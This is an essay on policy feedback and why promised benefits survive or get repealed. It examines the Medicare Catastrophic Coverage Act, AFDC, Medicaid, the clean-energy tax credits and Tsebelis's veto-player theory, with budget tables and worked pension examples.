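Everyone with Medicare's cover for doctors' bills, which meant nearly all enrollees, paid a flat premium of $4 a month in 1989, due to rise to $10.20 in 1993. This was to raise 37% of the money, and a surtax on enrollees who owed federal income tax was to raise the rest. Christensen and Kasten (1988), in *The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988*, a Congressional Budget Office paper, put the surtax at 15% of a person's tax bill, up to $800, so someone who owed $3,000 in income tax would owe another $450. They expected 36% of enrollees to pay some surtax in 1989 and 5% to pay the full $800. The rate was due to reach 28% by 1993, with a ceiling of $1,050.

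The fullest account of what followed is Flynn (1997), in *Fiscal Policy Implications of the 1988 Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, a master's thesis that relies heavily on news reports from the time. It reproduces the Budget Office's estimates of how the complete law would have changed an average enrollee's yearly costs:

| Enrollees by income | Medical bills | Premiums and surtax | Net change |
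|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 10% | −$237 | +$80 | −$158 |
| 11–30% | −$221 | +$81 | −$140 |
| 31–50% | −$195 | +$89 | −$106 |
| 51–70% | −$189 | +$157 | −$32 |
| 71–90% | −$171 | +$373 | +$203 |
| Richest 10% | −$161 | +$597 | +$436 |
| Everyone | −$194 | +$207 | +$13 |

The poorest 70% would have come out ahead, as the economist Marilyn Moon also noted in *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, and the richest 30% would have lost. Patashnik and Zelizer say that even the full $800 was less than the insurance value of the new benefits. But Christensen and Kasten concluded at the time that high-income enrollees would pay more than they could expect to get back, and their conclusion is safer to rely on because the Budget Office had done the calculation. Flynn says the average enrollee would have gained $159 a year, but he seems to count much of the same money twice, as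 a Medicare payment and as a smaller bill for the patient.

Many better-off enrollees also had little use for the benefits. More than 70% of enrollees had Medicaid or private insurance that filled Medicare's gaps, and some of the best private coverage came from former employers. The new law would have charged these retirees for coverage they already had, and members of the Senate Finance Committee heard in their *Open Executive Session to Consider Medicare Catastrophic Benefits* that some of them did not think they needed the law.

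**When benefits began.** The flat premium came out of Social Security cheques from January 1989. The only major benefit that year was extended hospital cover, which fewer than 4% of enrollees would use in a year. The ceiling on enrollees' payments for doctors' bills was to start in 1990, and general drug cover in 1991, when Medicare would pay half the cost above a $600 threshold. Drug cover was to reach its full level in 1993. Congress collected money early to build up a reserve, which was sensible budgeting but a political mistake, because enrollees were paying before most of the benefits began.

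Even the finished programme would have raised benefits for only about 22% of enrollees in any one year. This is normal for insurance, since most policyholders do not have a disaster each year, but it means most of the people paying would have received no extra benefits that year.

Opponents reacted to the surtax before anyone had paid it. It would have been due with tax returns filed in April 1990, but Congress cancelled it for every tax year after 1988, according to the House of Representatives' *Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Repeal Act of 1989* (1989).

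The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare, a lobby for older people, had campaigned against the law while Congress was still debating it, sending mass mailings that warned of an extra $800 a year. Opponents falsely claimed that every older person would pay this amount. Patashnik and Zelizer report that support then fell sharply, even among the poorer people who had the most to gain. In January 1989, associations of retired federal employees and retired military officers joined the campaign.

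The opponents also had a serious complaint, because the law left out long-term care in nursing homes, the catastrophic cost that older people feared most. Flynn reports that 80% of enrollees believed Medicare already covered this care.

AARP supported the law and published a poll in early 1989 in which people over 65 backed it by more than two to one. Flynn estimates that the vocal opponents were probably fewer than a third of enrollees, but they were organised and mostly well off, and Congress heard almost only from them. Senator John McCain, who wanted to delay most of the law, said that no more than ten of the 20,000 letters to his office supported it.

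In the spring of 1989 officials announced that the surtax would raise billions more than the programme needed, and opponents concluded that they were paying to reduce the federal deficit. Within a few months the expected cost of the drug benefit had doubled, and that of the extended nursing cover had risen about sixfold. These increases eliminated the surplus, so the surtax could no longer be cut easily.

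In August Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House committee responsible for the surtax, met angry older constituents in Chicago. One of them beat the bonnet of his car with a cane in front of television cameras. The House voted for repeal by 360 to 66 on 4 October. Two days later the Senate voted 99 to 0 to drop the surtax and most of the benefits while keeping the hospital cover, but it accepted the House's repeal in November.

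Repealing the law added roughly $4 billion to the next year's deficit because premiums were running ahead of benefits, so Congress did not do it to save money. By the earlier test, Congress gained relief from the people the law had angered and lost almost no votes by breaking the promise. Bill Gradison, one of the law's original authors in the House, said his colleagues saw no risk because "there weren't people on the other side saying, 'Hey, don't take it away.'"

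### Why the beneficiaries turned on the law

Policy feedback in this case came from older programmes. The political habits that had protected Social Security a few years earlier now worked against a surtax that fell only on the old, many of whom felt they had already paid.

The new law had no time to build its own constituency. The people who would gain from it were poorer and less politically active than those who lost from it, and most had not yet received any benefits.

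Despite the repeal, Congress kept the requirement that state Medicaid programmes pay Medicare's premiums and charges for enrollees below the poverty line, and the rule that let the husbands and wives of nursing-home residents keep more income. Medicaid still helps poor Medicare enrollees in this way. Very few of the people who gained could have defended these provisions, but no identifiable group had to pay for them and nobody campaigned against them. One example can't establish a rule, but it suggests that a weak group's benefit may be safer when nobody resents the cost than when it is bundled with something for a stronger group.

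A different design might have saved the rest. The GAO report estimated that raising Medicare's payroll tax from 1.45% to 1.70% would cover the entire cost, at about $1.50 a week for an average worker. That would have spread the cost over tens of millions of people, who would barely have noticed it. The drug benefit that Congress added to Medicare in 2003 did not start fully until 2006, but it has lasted. Enrolment was voluntary, and general tax revenue covered most of the cost. Delay alone is therefore probably not fatal to a reform. It is worse when a well-organised group also has to pay before the benefits begin.

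### Why feedback often fails to appear

Patashnik and Zelizer use cases like this to argue that policy feedback is much less reliable than its best-known examples suggest, and they ask why it fails to appear.

A common reason reforms are undone is that their benefits are too small. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s began as a plan to spend heavily on about a dozen poor cities and see whether this could break the cycle of poverty. To win votes in Congress, its sponsors extended it until 227 congressional districts were eligible, without increasing total spending. This compromise got the law passed, but it left each place with so little that nobody cared much about keeping the programme, and within a few years the government had folded it into another fund.

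Social Security nearly failed because workers began paying the tax in 1937 but, under the original law, would not have received pensions until 1942. Meanwhile, a separate programme for poor old people was already paying out and becoming more popular. In 1939 Congress moved the first pensions up to 1940, made them more generous and covered more people, and in 1950 it improved them again. On this account, Social Security's strong constituency owes a lot to legislators who noticed the problem and still had the votes to fix it. Congress did not fix the Catastrophic Coverage Act in this way, although both houses considered several repairs.

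Reforms can also be undone because they lack institutional support. A reform often adds new rules on top of old ones, which political scientists call layering, and leaves the old agencies and committees free to work against it. Some reforms have too little authority behind them. After the American Civil War, policy feedback worked as expected, and Black southerners won elections and built dense local organisations. But they depended on federal courts and soldiers to protect their rights. When the government withdrew the troops and judges ruled against Black southerners, white southerners used violence and new laws to stop them voting and take away the political resources they had gained.

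Opponents affect whether a reform lasts, and its designers can try to divide them. In Washington Monthly in 2020, Patashnik gave the example of limits on methane leaks. Oil and gas companies that already leak little might support the limits, because their dirtier competitors would face higher costs. He also advised politicians to make sure voters see benefits before the other party returns to power, because laws are most at risk in their first decade.

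The Affordable Care Act of 2010 failed on several of these counts. It passed without Republican votes, and its largest benefits took about four years to arrive. It survived anyway, helped by Medicaid and by the governors, hospitals and insurers who had a stake in it, but it lost the main tools for some of its goals. As Patashnik told Matt Grossmann on a political science podcast, Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance, a tax on expensive health plans, and a board meant to control costs. Economists had thought the cost controls especially important, but hardly anyone experienced them as a personal benefit.

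### How much do six cases prove?

*Reforms at Risk* has an advantage over much of the research on policy feedback because it includes reforms that failed. But it covers only six cases, all prominent American reforms that Patashnik chose.

The cases also make it hard to tell the conditions apart. This is a rough coding of the five described here:

| Reform | Old network broken up? | Institutions changed? | Large investments? | Lasted? |
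|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emissions trading | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tax reform, 1986 | No | No | Few | Partly |
| Farm law, 1996 | No | No | Some, in planting | Partly |
| Catastrophic Coverage Act | No | No | No | No |

The conditions mostly appear together or not at all, so their effects are hard to separate. Airline deregulation may have lasted mainly because the Civil Aeronautics Board was closed, or mainly because of the airlines' investments. A better test would need reforms that had one condition without the others.

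The argument also risks becoming circular if researchers use a reform's survival to decide whether the conditions for survival were met. If Congress had brought back fare regulation in 1985, it would have been natural to say that the old airline network had never really broken up. To explain why reforms last, the argument needs conditions that a researcher can judge before knowing the result. Some are easy to judge this way, since anyone could read the clause closing the board in 1978, and investment can be measured as it happens. It is much harder to tell in advance whether a network of interests has broken up or has only lost for now.

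Patashnik has tried to make the argument more predictive. In the Grossmann interview, he described work with the political scientist Kent Weaver on warning signs that are visible when a law passes, such as widely spread benefits combined with large early losses for a particular group. The Catastrophic Coverage Act had both, but the researchers already knew it had been repealed when they drew up the list, so the signs still need testing on newer laws. Steve Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) warmly recommends Patashnik's book, but this is also weak evidence because Kelman led the purchasing reforms that the book uses as a case. Larger statistical studies of repeal are a better check on whether the pattern holds generally.

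Emissions trading is another check on the book's argument, because much of its history came after the book was published. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that would have tightened the limits on sulphur dioxide in the eastern states, and the price of an allowance rose above $1,000. In July 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against the 2005 rule, partly because trading across a whole region could not guarantee that each state stopped harming its neighbours, and prices fell sharply. The replacement rule in 2011 used new allowances and restricted trading between states. By 2012 the original allowances were almost worthless.

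The allowances that companies had saved lost most of their value, so investment did not protect the market. One reason is that the threat came from a court interpreting a statute, and lobbying has little effect on judges. Another is that the most expensive investments, in equipment to remove sulphur, no longer depended on the market. Companies with this equipment could meet the new rules without trading, and as more companies installed it, demand for allowances fell.

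The 1990 law is still in force, and sulphur dioxide emissions kept falling, partly because of other regulations and cheap natural gas. The reform lasted if durability means that the air stayed clean, but not if it means that the trading system kept working. Investors defend the part of a policy that their assets depend on, and that part can shrink after they invest.

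## Why are programmes with many beneficiaries sometimes cut anyway?

The 1935 law that created Social Security pensions also set up a much smaller programme of cash payments for poor children, later called Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). By the mid-1990s both programmes were sixty years old and had millions of recipients. Congress has kept the pensions, but in 1996 it voted to abolish AFDC, by 328 to 101 in the House and 78 to 21 in the Senate. More than 12 million people, most of them children, were receiving AFDC at the time.

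A programme can be old and have many beneficiaries and still be cut. Its survival also depends on what the public thinks of the recipients, whether anyone else earns money from it, and whether politicians fear their own party more than the people the cuts would hurt.

### Sympathy and the end of AFDC

Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, sorted the groups that policies affect by their political power and their public image:

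| | Positive image | Negative image |
|---|---|---|
| **Powerful** | Advantaged: older people, veterans, business | Contenders: the rich, big unions |
| **Weak** | Dependents: children, mothers, disabled people | Deviants: criminals, drug addicts |

Officials gain from helping an advantaged group because its members are grateful and everyone else approves. Punishing deviants is safe because they can't retaliate and the public approves of it. Officials tend to help contenders quietly and impose burdens on them that are mostly symbolic. Dependents get sympathy but little money because they can do little for politicians.

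Schneider and Ingram offered the table as a guess at how an elected official might see each group, and they expected politicians to argue over where each one belongs. Almost 25 years later, Kreitzer and Smith (2018), in *Reproducible and Replicable*, pointed out that nobody had systematically classified groups this way or tested how far people agree about them. Without such a test, researchers can too easily reason backwards, taking a cut in a group's benefits as proof that the group had a bad image.

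Schneider and Ingram give mothers and children as examples of dependents, so their typology predicts AFDC's meagre benefits. States set the payments and mostly failed to raise them with prices, so a typical benefit lost about half its purchasing power between 1970 and 1996. This policy drift was under way long before the programme was repealed.

The typology does not obviously predict abolition. To abolish the programme, politicians had to persuade voters to see the mothers as adults who chose not to work. Schneider and Ingram describe this tactic, in which officials divide a group into deserving and undeserving members. Race made voters easier to persuade. Martin Gilens argued in *Why Americans Hate Welfare* that many white Americans associated the programme with Black people and stereotyped Black people as lazy. *Beyond Deservingness* (2015) compares how Congress discussed poverty in 1964–68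 and in 1981–96, and connects the two periods' very different policies to how lawmakers described the poor.

The 1996 law replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families. It required recipients to work and limited most families to five years of federal aid in a lifetime. States no longer had to pay every eligible family. They received a fixed federal grant of about $16.5 billion a year, which Congress has never raised to match inflation, so it now buys roughly half of what it did then.

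AFDC recipients did little to stop the cuts, and the programme itself may be part of the reason. Joe Soss interviewed people on AFDC and people on disability insurance. Those on AFDC had learned from their caseworkers that complaining was pointless or risky, and they expected the same from government in general. People on disability insurance had much better experiences and were more confident that officials would listen.

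The earned income tax credit, like AFDC before it, goes largely to low-income parents, including many single mothers, but it pays only people who work. Congress expanded it greatly in 1993, three years before it abolished AFDC. The contrast suggests that the work condition mattered more to voters than who the recipients were, though the programme's public image is probably not the whole explanation, since the credit also helps employers who pay low wages.

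### Why Medicaid had better allies

Families on AFDC automatically qualified for Medicaid, so the two programmes served many of the same people. In 1995 the Republican majority in Congress passed a budget that would have turned both into fixed grants to the states, and President Bill Clinton vetoed it. He signed the welfare law in 1996 only after Republicans had dropped the Medicaid changes. That law abolished AFDC, but Medicaid survived.

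Campbell (2025), in *Policy Feedbacks and Medicaid on Its 60th Anniversary*, reviews the usual explanations for Medicaid's durability. The most important, according to Frank Thompson and Shanna Rose, is that the federal government matches state spending without a ceiling. At the lowest matching rate, it pays half. A state that wants to save $100 million of its own money must therefore cut its programme by $200 million. The Affordable Care Act offered states a 90% federal share for adults it newly made eligible, so a state would have to cut $1 billion from their coverage to save $100 million.

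However, the federal government had matched state spending on AFDC as well as Medicaid, and most Republican governors still supported fixed grants for both programmes in the 1990s. They wanted more control, and many states expected to get more money from the welfare grant because it was based on earlier years, when more families were claiming. Matching funds give governors a reason to defend a programme, but a good enough offer can persuade them to give up the match.

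The clearer difference is that Medicaid pays hospitals, nursing homes and doctors, while AFDC paid only poor families. Hospitals have long complained that Medicaid pays too little, but they prefer its rates to treating uninsured patients for nothing. They are also among the largest employers in many congressional districts. When a family lost its AFDC payment, no comparable organisation lost income.

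Medicaid also covers people who have more money and are viewed more favourably, such as formerly middle-class people in nursing homes and disabled children. Their relatives have fought hard against cuts, but Campbell warns that the evidence for their influence is anecdotal because surveys rarely identify them.

Poorer recipients contribute less politically. Oregon's Medicaid lottery showed that new enrolment increases voting, but that the effect fades by the next election. Voters sometimes punish politicians who take Medicaid away, but not severely. After Tennessee removed a large number of people from the programme in the mid-2000s, its governor did worse in counties where more people had lost coverage, but he still won every county when he ran for re-election.

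Allies cannot always secure a programme either. Ten Republican-led states, many with large uninsured Black and Latino populations, have refused to expand Medicaid under the ACA, even though the federal government would pay 90% of the cost and their hospitals would benefit.

### The 2017 repeal and the 2025 cuts

The ACA subsidises private insurance for people without other cover, stops insurers from refusing people who are ill, and pays states to extend Medicaid. Republicans had promised for years to repeal it when they won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2016. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in March 2017 that 24 million people would lose insurance under the House bill. *Mercy and Malice* recounts the repeal effort from inside Congress.

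The main associations of doctors, hospitals and older people all opposed the bill. *The Takeaway*, an account by the advocacy group Community Catalyst, says that the large public protests would not have stopped the bill without the health industry's opposition. *Trump and the Affordable Care Act* says that most Republican governors supported their party but a significant minority obstructed it. In July the Senate rejected a last, much narrower bill by 51 votes to 49.

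Many observers concluded that the benefits were now safe. The Commonwealth Fund's *Four Health Care Takeaways* drew the lesson that benefits are hard to take away once granted.

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that will cut about $1 trillion from federal health programmes over ten years (Gaffney, McCormick and colleagues, 2026). Most of the cuts are to Medicaid. Adults who gained coverage through the Affordable Care Act's expansion must document 80 hours a month of work or volunteering, and the Congressional Budget Office expects about 5 million people to lose coverage because of this rule by 2034.

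The law also limits a financing method that hospitals like. Suppose a state taxes its hospitals $40 million and spends the money on higher Medicaid payments to them. If the federal share is 60%, the federal government adds $60 million and the hospitals receive $100 million. After the tax, the hospitals are $60 million better off, and the state has spent none of its own money. Critics at a conservative think tank called this "money laundering", and the argument persuaded many Republicans.

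The health industry opposed the law, as it had in 2017. KFF Health News' *In Rush To Satisfy Trump, GOP Delivers Blow to Health Industry* reports that nearly all the lobbyists interviewed said they lost because Republicans in Congress were more afraid of Trump than of their local hospitals. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed the bill because of its Medicaid cuts. Trump threatened to support a challenger against him, and Tillis announced his retirement soon afterwards. Hospitals had also lost goodwill among Republicans by supporting the ACA. Some lobbyists thought the industry had not campaigned hard enough.

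The bill's contents probably mattered as much. The 2017 bills were about health, so a legislator could vote against one without giving up much else. Kidney, in *Parsing the Policy*, calls the 2025 law "not a healthcare bill in the true sense", because it also extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts and paid for immigration enforcement. A Republican who wanted to save Medicaid had to vote against all of that. The Medicaid savings also helped to pay for the tax cuts, so people who wanted the tax cuts had a reason to support the Medicaid cuts.

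Supporters also presented the law as removing people who should not have been enrolled. In May 2025, Trump had told House Republicans not to mess with Medicaid, and the White House had circulated polls on the political risk (Lane 2025). The Foundation for Government Accountability's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act Mends Medicaid and Helps Hospitals*, for example, attributes rising costs to "able-bodied adults". The same division between deserving and undeserving recipients had worked against AFDC.

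The difference between the 2017 and 2025 outcomes is easy to overstate, because three Republican senators voted no each time. The party had 52 seats in 2017 and lost 49 to 51. In 2025 it had 53, so the vote was tied and the vice president broke the tie in its favour. Rand Paul, one of the three in 2025, objected mainly to the increase in government borrowing, so only two were defending Medicaid. Lisa Murkowski, who had voted no in 2017, voted yes after winning concessions for Alaska.

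The allies' lobbying also stopped Congress from lowering the 90% federal share or capping federal funding, either of which would have cut billions more. Rural hospitals and other providers got a $50 billion fund, and the limits on provider taxes will not start until 2028. This fits the idea that allies defend their own income first, since hospitals won money and time for themselves while recipients got the work requirement. Even so, hospitals expect to lose a lot. Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *How Will the Changing Federal Policy Landscape Affect Hospitals* (2026) warned that more uninsured patients and unpaid bills could make it hard for them to provide adequate care.

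### The clean-energy tax credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make their parts. No Republican in Congress voted for it, but many of its supporters hoped it would last because so much of the money was going to Republican areas. In August 2024 E2, a business group that favours clean energy, counted 334 large projects that companies had announced since the law passed, worth $126 billion. Republican districts had nearly 60% of the projects and 85% of the investment.

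At first this seemed to work. That month, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the credits hastily. In March 2025, 21 signed a similar letter, and in April four Republican senators, including Murkowski and Tillis, wrote their own.

The House passed its version of the budget law in May by 215 to 214, so a handful of these members could have stopped it, but none voted against it. Andrew Garbarino, who had organised the letters in the House, missed that vote and supported the final bill in July. Only two House Republicans opposed the final bill, one because of the deficit and the other mainly because of Medicaid. Of the four senators, only Tillis voted no.

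The result was uneven:

| Credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Buying an electric car | Ended on 30 September 2025, instead of 2032 |
| Home solar panels | Ended on 31 December 2025, instead of 2034 |
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects that start building by 4 July 2026 or are running by the end of 2027 |
| Nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Kept for projects that start building by 2033, then reduced |
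| Factories making clean-energy parts | Mostly kept, but wind parts lose it after 2027 |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised for some uses |
| Low-carbon fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029 |

New limits on suppliers linked to China apply to much of what remains. Three days after signing the law, Trump also ordered the Treasury to tighten its rules on when a wind or solar project counts as started.

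Most of the credits that survived already had support in the Republican coalition. Oil companies have an interest in carbon capture, and farm states in fuels made from crops. Investment did help protect the factories' credit, which largely survived, but battery factories also depend on sales of electric cars, and the credit for car buyers ended first. Developers who had already started building could usually keep their wind and solar credits, which made repeal easier because most of the losses fell on future projects and workers not yet hired.

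The threats of lawmakers who wanted to keep the credits were also weak, because these members wanted the bill's tax cuts, and ending the credits would raise roughly $500 billion over ten years to help pay for them. Conservatives who wanted to end the credits said they might bring down the whole bill, and colleagues believed them. Voters gave the credits' supporters in Congress little reason to hold out. A Washington Post–University of Maryland poll in 2023, a year after the law passed, found that about seven in ten Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Someone who gets a job at a new battery plant may well credit the company, and a Republican representative who voted against the law can still attend the plant's opening.

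### Policies that create their own opponents

Much of the research on policy feedback is about how policies gain supporters. In 2015, Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways a policy can create pressure for its own replacement, a process they called self-undermining feedback.

Organised interests may campaign against a programme after discovering losses they did not foresee. Leah Stokes found this in American states that required utilities to use more renewable power. Utilities and fossil-fuel companies at first underestimated the cost of some of these laws, and campaigned to weaken the laws once they understood it.

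Voters also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and politicians can exploit this. In late 2013 insurers cancelled millions of policies that did not meet the ACA's standards. Barack Obama had promised that people could keep plans they liked, so Republicans could easily attack the law, and the larger number of people gaining insurance did little to counter the attack.

Third, a policy's problems may lead people to develop workable alternatives. Before 1996 most states had federal permission to experiment with work requirements and time limits in AFDC, so Congress had models to copy. In 2017, by contrast, Republicans could not agree on a replacement for the ACA that avoided leaving millions of people uninsured.

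Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, focuses more on a policy's opponents. He defines backlash as mobilisation against a policy, during or after its enactment, that weakens the policy's supporters and makes it less likely to become entrenched or grow. A group may mobilise because it is losing money, or because it thinks the policy disrespects its values or status. He considers backlash a particular danger for policies that help scattered or poor people.

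His suggestions include making a programme more redistributive only after it is well established, and relying more on taxes that people barely notice. The surtax that led to the repeal of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act was redistributive from the start and easy to notice.

Neither idea explains very well why the clean-energy credits were cut. Republicans opposed them from the start, before the law could have hurt anyone, which looks more like ordinary party conflict than feedback. To show that a policy undermined itself, a researcher would need evidence that opposition grew because of the policy's effects.

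### Is feedback weak or slow?

Defenders of the theory can reply that the clean-energy law was less than three years old when Congress cut it, an age at which even Social Security had few defenders among the public. *Beyond Positive and Negative*, by Busemeyer, Abrassart and Nezi, argues that scholars often disagree because they measure different periods. Research in Pierson's tradition covers decades and finds that people come to support the institutions they live with. Research on short-term opinion finds that the public behaves like a thermostat, wanting less spending when it rises and more when it falls, and both findings can hold for the same programme.

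The ACA seems to fit this account. Fewer than 40% of Americans viewed it favourably in some polls in 2014, and more than 60% did in 2025. As the thermostat model would predict, much of the early improvement came in 2017, when Republicans were trying to repeal the law, but support did not fall back after the threat passed. Brookings' *Obamacare's Popularity Is the Republicans' Problem* argues that the law is now almost as dangerous to attack as Social Security. In autumn 2025 Democrats shut down the government for 43 days over extra insurance subsidies that were about to expire, and some Republicans in competitive districts also wanted to keep them. The subsidies still expired at the end of the year, as public support protects a benefit less when opponents only have to let a deadline pass.

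Jacobs and Mettler use public opinion about the ACA in *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics* to argue that feedback does not always occur and that other forces can offset it. This seems to me to fit these cases, because feedback being slow to develop cannot explain all of them. AFDC had sixty years to build a constituency and was weaker at the end than in the middle.

The claim that policy feedback is slow is also hard to test unless its supporters say how long feedback should take and for which kinds of programme.

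The 2025 law will eventually provide some evidence of whether voters punish such cuts. A poll in June 2025 by KFF, a health research group, found that about 64% of Americans viewed the bill unfavourably, but people who dislike a bill do not necessarily vote against the politicians who passed it. The November 2026 midterm elections will be a poor test, because the work requirement does not become mandatory until 2027. Barro, in *Enactment of the OBBB Is Just the End of the Beginning*, notes that some voters will notice other changes sooner, such as more expensive insurance and cuts to food assistance, and that states may start adjusting their budgets early. He also thinks that ending the electric-car credits may help Republicans. By the 2028 election many more people will have lost Medicaid, and it should be easier to see whether they, their relatives and their hospitals can punish anyone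 politically for it.

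## Are institutional hurdles enough to protect a promise?

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate. The 2025 law that cut Medicaid passed with 50 votes and the vice president's tie-breaker because Republicans used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills by simple majority. Under the ordinary rules, Democrats could have blocked the law without help from hospitals, governors or anyone else.

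Hurdles of this kind look especially useful to beneficiaries with few defenders, because the 60-vote rule applies to a bill regardless of how popular or organised the people it would hurt are.

### Veto players

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (George Tsebelis, 1995) sets out the standard theory of such hurdles. It compares countries by who has to agree before policy can change, whereas scholars had usually compared presidential systems with parliamentary ones, or two-party systems with multiparty ones. Tsebelis called the people and bodies who have to agree veto players. The US constitution creates three of them: the House, the Senate and the president. In a country run by a coalition, such as Italy, each party in the coalition is usually a veto player. Britain normally has only one, the governing party.

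The status quo is the existing policy, which stays in place if the veto players cannot agree on a change. Tsebelis assumes that each veto player has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is closest to it. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, and the set of such changes is called the winset. If the winset is empty, the status quo stays in place however much any one player dislikes it.

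Suppose a pension's generosity is measured on a scale from 0 (no pension) to 100. A country has two veto players, a lower house that would ideally set the pension at 40 and an upper house that would set it at 70. The pension is now 60. The upper house blocks any cut because it would move the pension further from 70, and the lower house blocks any increase because it would move the pension further from 40. The pension therefore stays at 60.

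An election then moves the upper house's preferred pension from 70 to 50. The lower house prefers anything between 20 and 60 to the current pension of 60, and the upper house now prefers anything between 40 and 60. Both would therefore accept any pension between 40 and 60, so the pension can be cut even though both houses must still agree.

The same election could lead to a pension cut of 10 points or 19, depending on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis uses the term agenda setter for a player who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the upper house is the agenda setter, it proposes 50, its ideal. If the lower house is, it can propose 41, which the upper house will accept because 41 is 9 points from its ideal and 60 is 10 points away.

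Adding a president with a veto might help the pensioners, but only if the president's views are different enough from those of the two houses:

| President's ideal pension | Changes that all three accept |
|---|---|
| 45 | Anything between 40 and 60 |
| 58 | Anything between 56 and 60 |
| 65 | None |

A president who wants a pension of 45 makes no difference, because the president would also accept any change that both houses want. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, describes such a player as "absorbed" by the others. The number of bodies that must approve a cut is therefore a poor guide to how safe a pension is. The pension is safe from cuts if at least one of those bodies wants it to be 60 or more.

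Hurdles can also fail because the promise is too generous. If the houses were at their original positions of 40 and 70, they could cut a pension of 80 immediately, since both would prefer any amount between 60 and 80.

Politicians can sometimes avoid a veto player. In 1986 the French president, François Mitterrand, refused to sign decrees that the right-wing majority in parliament wanted. As Tsebelis notes, the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. In 1987 the members of what is now the European Union agreed to decide many questions by qualified majority (a large majority of votes) instead of unanimity. Within five years they had passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market. The US Senate could abolish its 60-vote rule by simple majority, as it already has for judges and other presidential appointments.

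### Hurdles protect whatever is already law

Now suppose the two houses want pensions of 5 and 70. If a pension of 60 already exists, they cannot agree to cut it. If there is no pension, the house that wants 5 will accept nothing above 10. The same two houses would either keep a generous pension for decades or never create more than a token one, depending on what an earlier legislature had done.

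Tsebelis (2002) makes a similar point about budgets in *Veto Players*. He expects governments with many veto players to keep doing what they already do, which means high deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. Some economists argue instead that such governments run larger deficits. Tsebelis takes no general position on whether stability is good, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo.

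Hurdles seem to slow new legislation. *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* covers all 17,663 public laws of that period and finds that divided government, when different parties control the presidency and at least one house of Congress, reduced landmark laws by about 30%. David Mayhew had found that the United States passed about as many landmark laws under divided government as under unified government, when one party controls everything. Tsebelis explained Mayhew's result by the filibuster, in which senators block a bill by refusing to end debate. Since 41 senators can do this, the minority party is usually a veto player even under unified government. The paper finds that Mayhew missed the reduction because he combined series of laws that behaved differently over time.

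A group that has not yet been promised anything is therefore worse off with more hurdles. This includes AI systems, particularly where a legislature has already passed an exclusion law barring them from legal personhood. Supporters of a promise would then have to get the law's repeal past every veto player.

Hurdles to passing laws also work against a promise that has an expiry date, because the promise ends unless the legislature renews it. The extra health insurance subsidies, for example, needed a new law to continue past the end of 2025, and they expired. Promises that need the legislature to approve funding every year have the same weakness.

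### Drift and non-enforcement

Institutional hurdles only block changes that need approval. In the earlier example, the lower house wants a pension of 40 and the upper house wants 70. If the law fixes the pension in cash, 3% inflation reduces the value of a pension of 60 to about 45 after ten years. The upper house would never have voted for that cut, but inflation doesn't need its vote. When the upper house tries to restore the pension, the lower house refuses, because 45 is closer to its ideal than anything higher.

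Inflation keeps eroding the pension until it reaches about 40, after fourteen years. Below that level both houses want to raise it again, but only a little. The lower house gets the full cut it wanted without its members having to vote for it.

*The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) describes drift as ubiquitous in the United States because gridlock is so common there. American labour law is one of its four cases. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives workers the right to form unions, but its penalties for employers who interfere are negligible. An employer who illegally fires a union organiser generally owes back pay, minus whatever the worker has earned elsewhere since, and pays no fine. As employers became more willing to fight unions, the law protected workers less.

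Supporters of unions tried repeatedly to update federal labor law. In 1992 and 1994, bills had majority support in both houses of Congress, but opponents blocked them with a filibuster. Larger reforms failed in 1978 and 2009. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s, and about 6% do now. The law remained formally stable throughout this decline, though drift explains only part of it, since manufacturing jobs also disappeared.

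Galvin and Hacker argue that drift creates its own policy feedback. As a policy weakens, the people it fails adapt, demand something new or form new organisations, but the old policy still limits what they can do. Federal labour law largely prevents states from regulating unions, so workers' organisations have put more effort into areas that states and cities control, such as minimum wages.

Legislators can prevent one kind of drift by making adjustment automatic. In 1972 Congress linked Social Security pensions to prices, with annual increases from 1975. Pensions now keep their value unless Congress passes a law to reduce them. When Congress needed to save money in 1983, it voted for a small but visible cut, delaying that year's increase and all later ones by six months. Indexing a payment is much easier than writing a formula that keeps a right to form a union effective as employers change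 their tactics.

Officials and judges can also change a policy without passing a law. Tsebelis expects them to be more independent where there are many veto players, because the legislature will struggle to overrule them. Hurdles that protect a promise from legislators can therefore make it more exposed to officials and judges. If an agency interprets the rules so strictly that the pension of 60 is effectively worth 45, the two houses are as stuck as they were with inflation.

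The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution is a severe example of a promise broken without being repealed. Since 1870 it has forbidden the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Repealing it would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, about the highest hurdle in American law. Southern states still kept most Black citizens from voting, and Congress did not enforce the amendment effectively until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

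### When the veto players agree

The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the sale of alcohol, had the same formal protection as the Fifteenth. It took effect in January 1920, and the country repealed it in December 1933. By then the ban was unpopular, governments badly needed the revenue from taxing alcohol, and both parties' 1932 platforms called for a change. The hurdles were as high as before, but most of the people who could have blocked repeal no longer wanted to.

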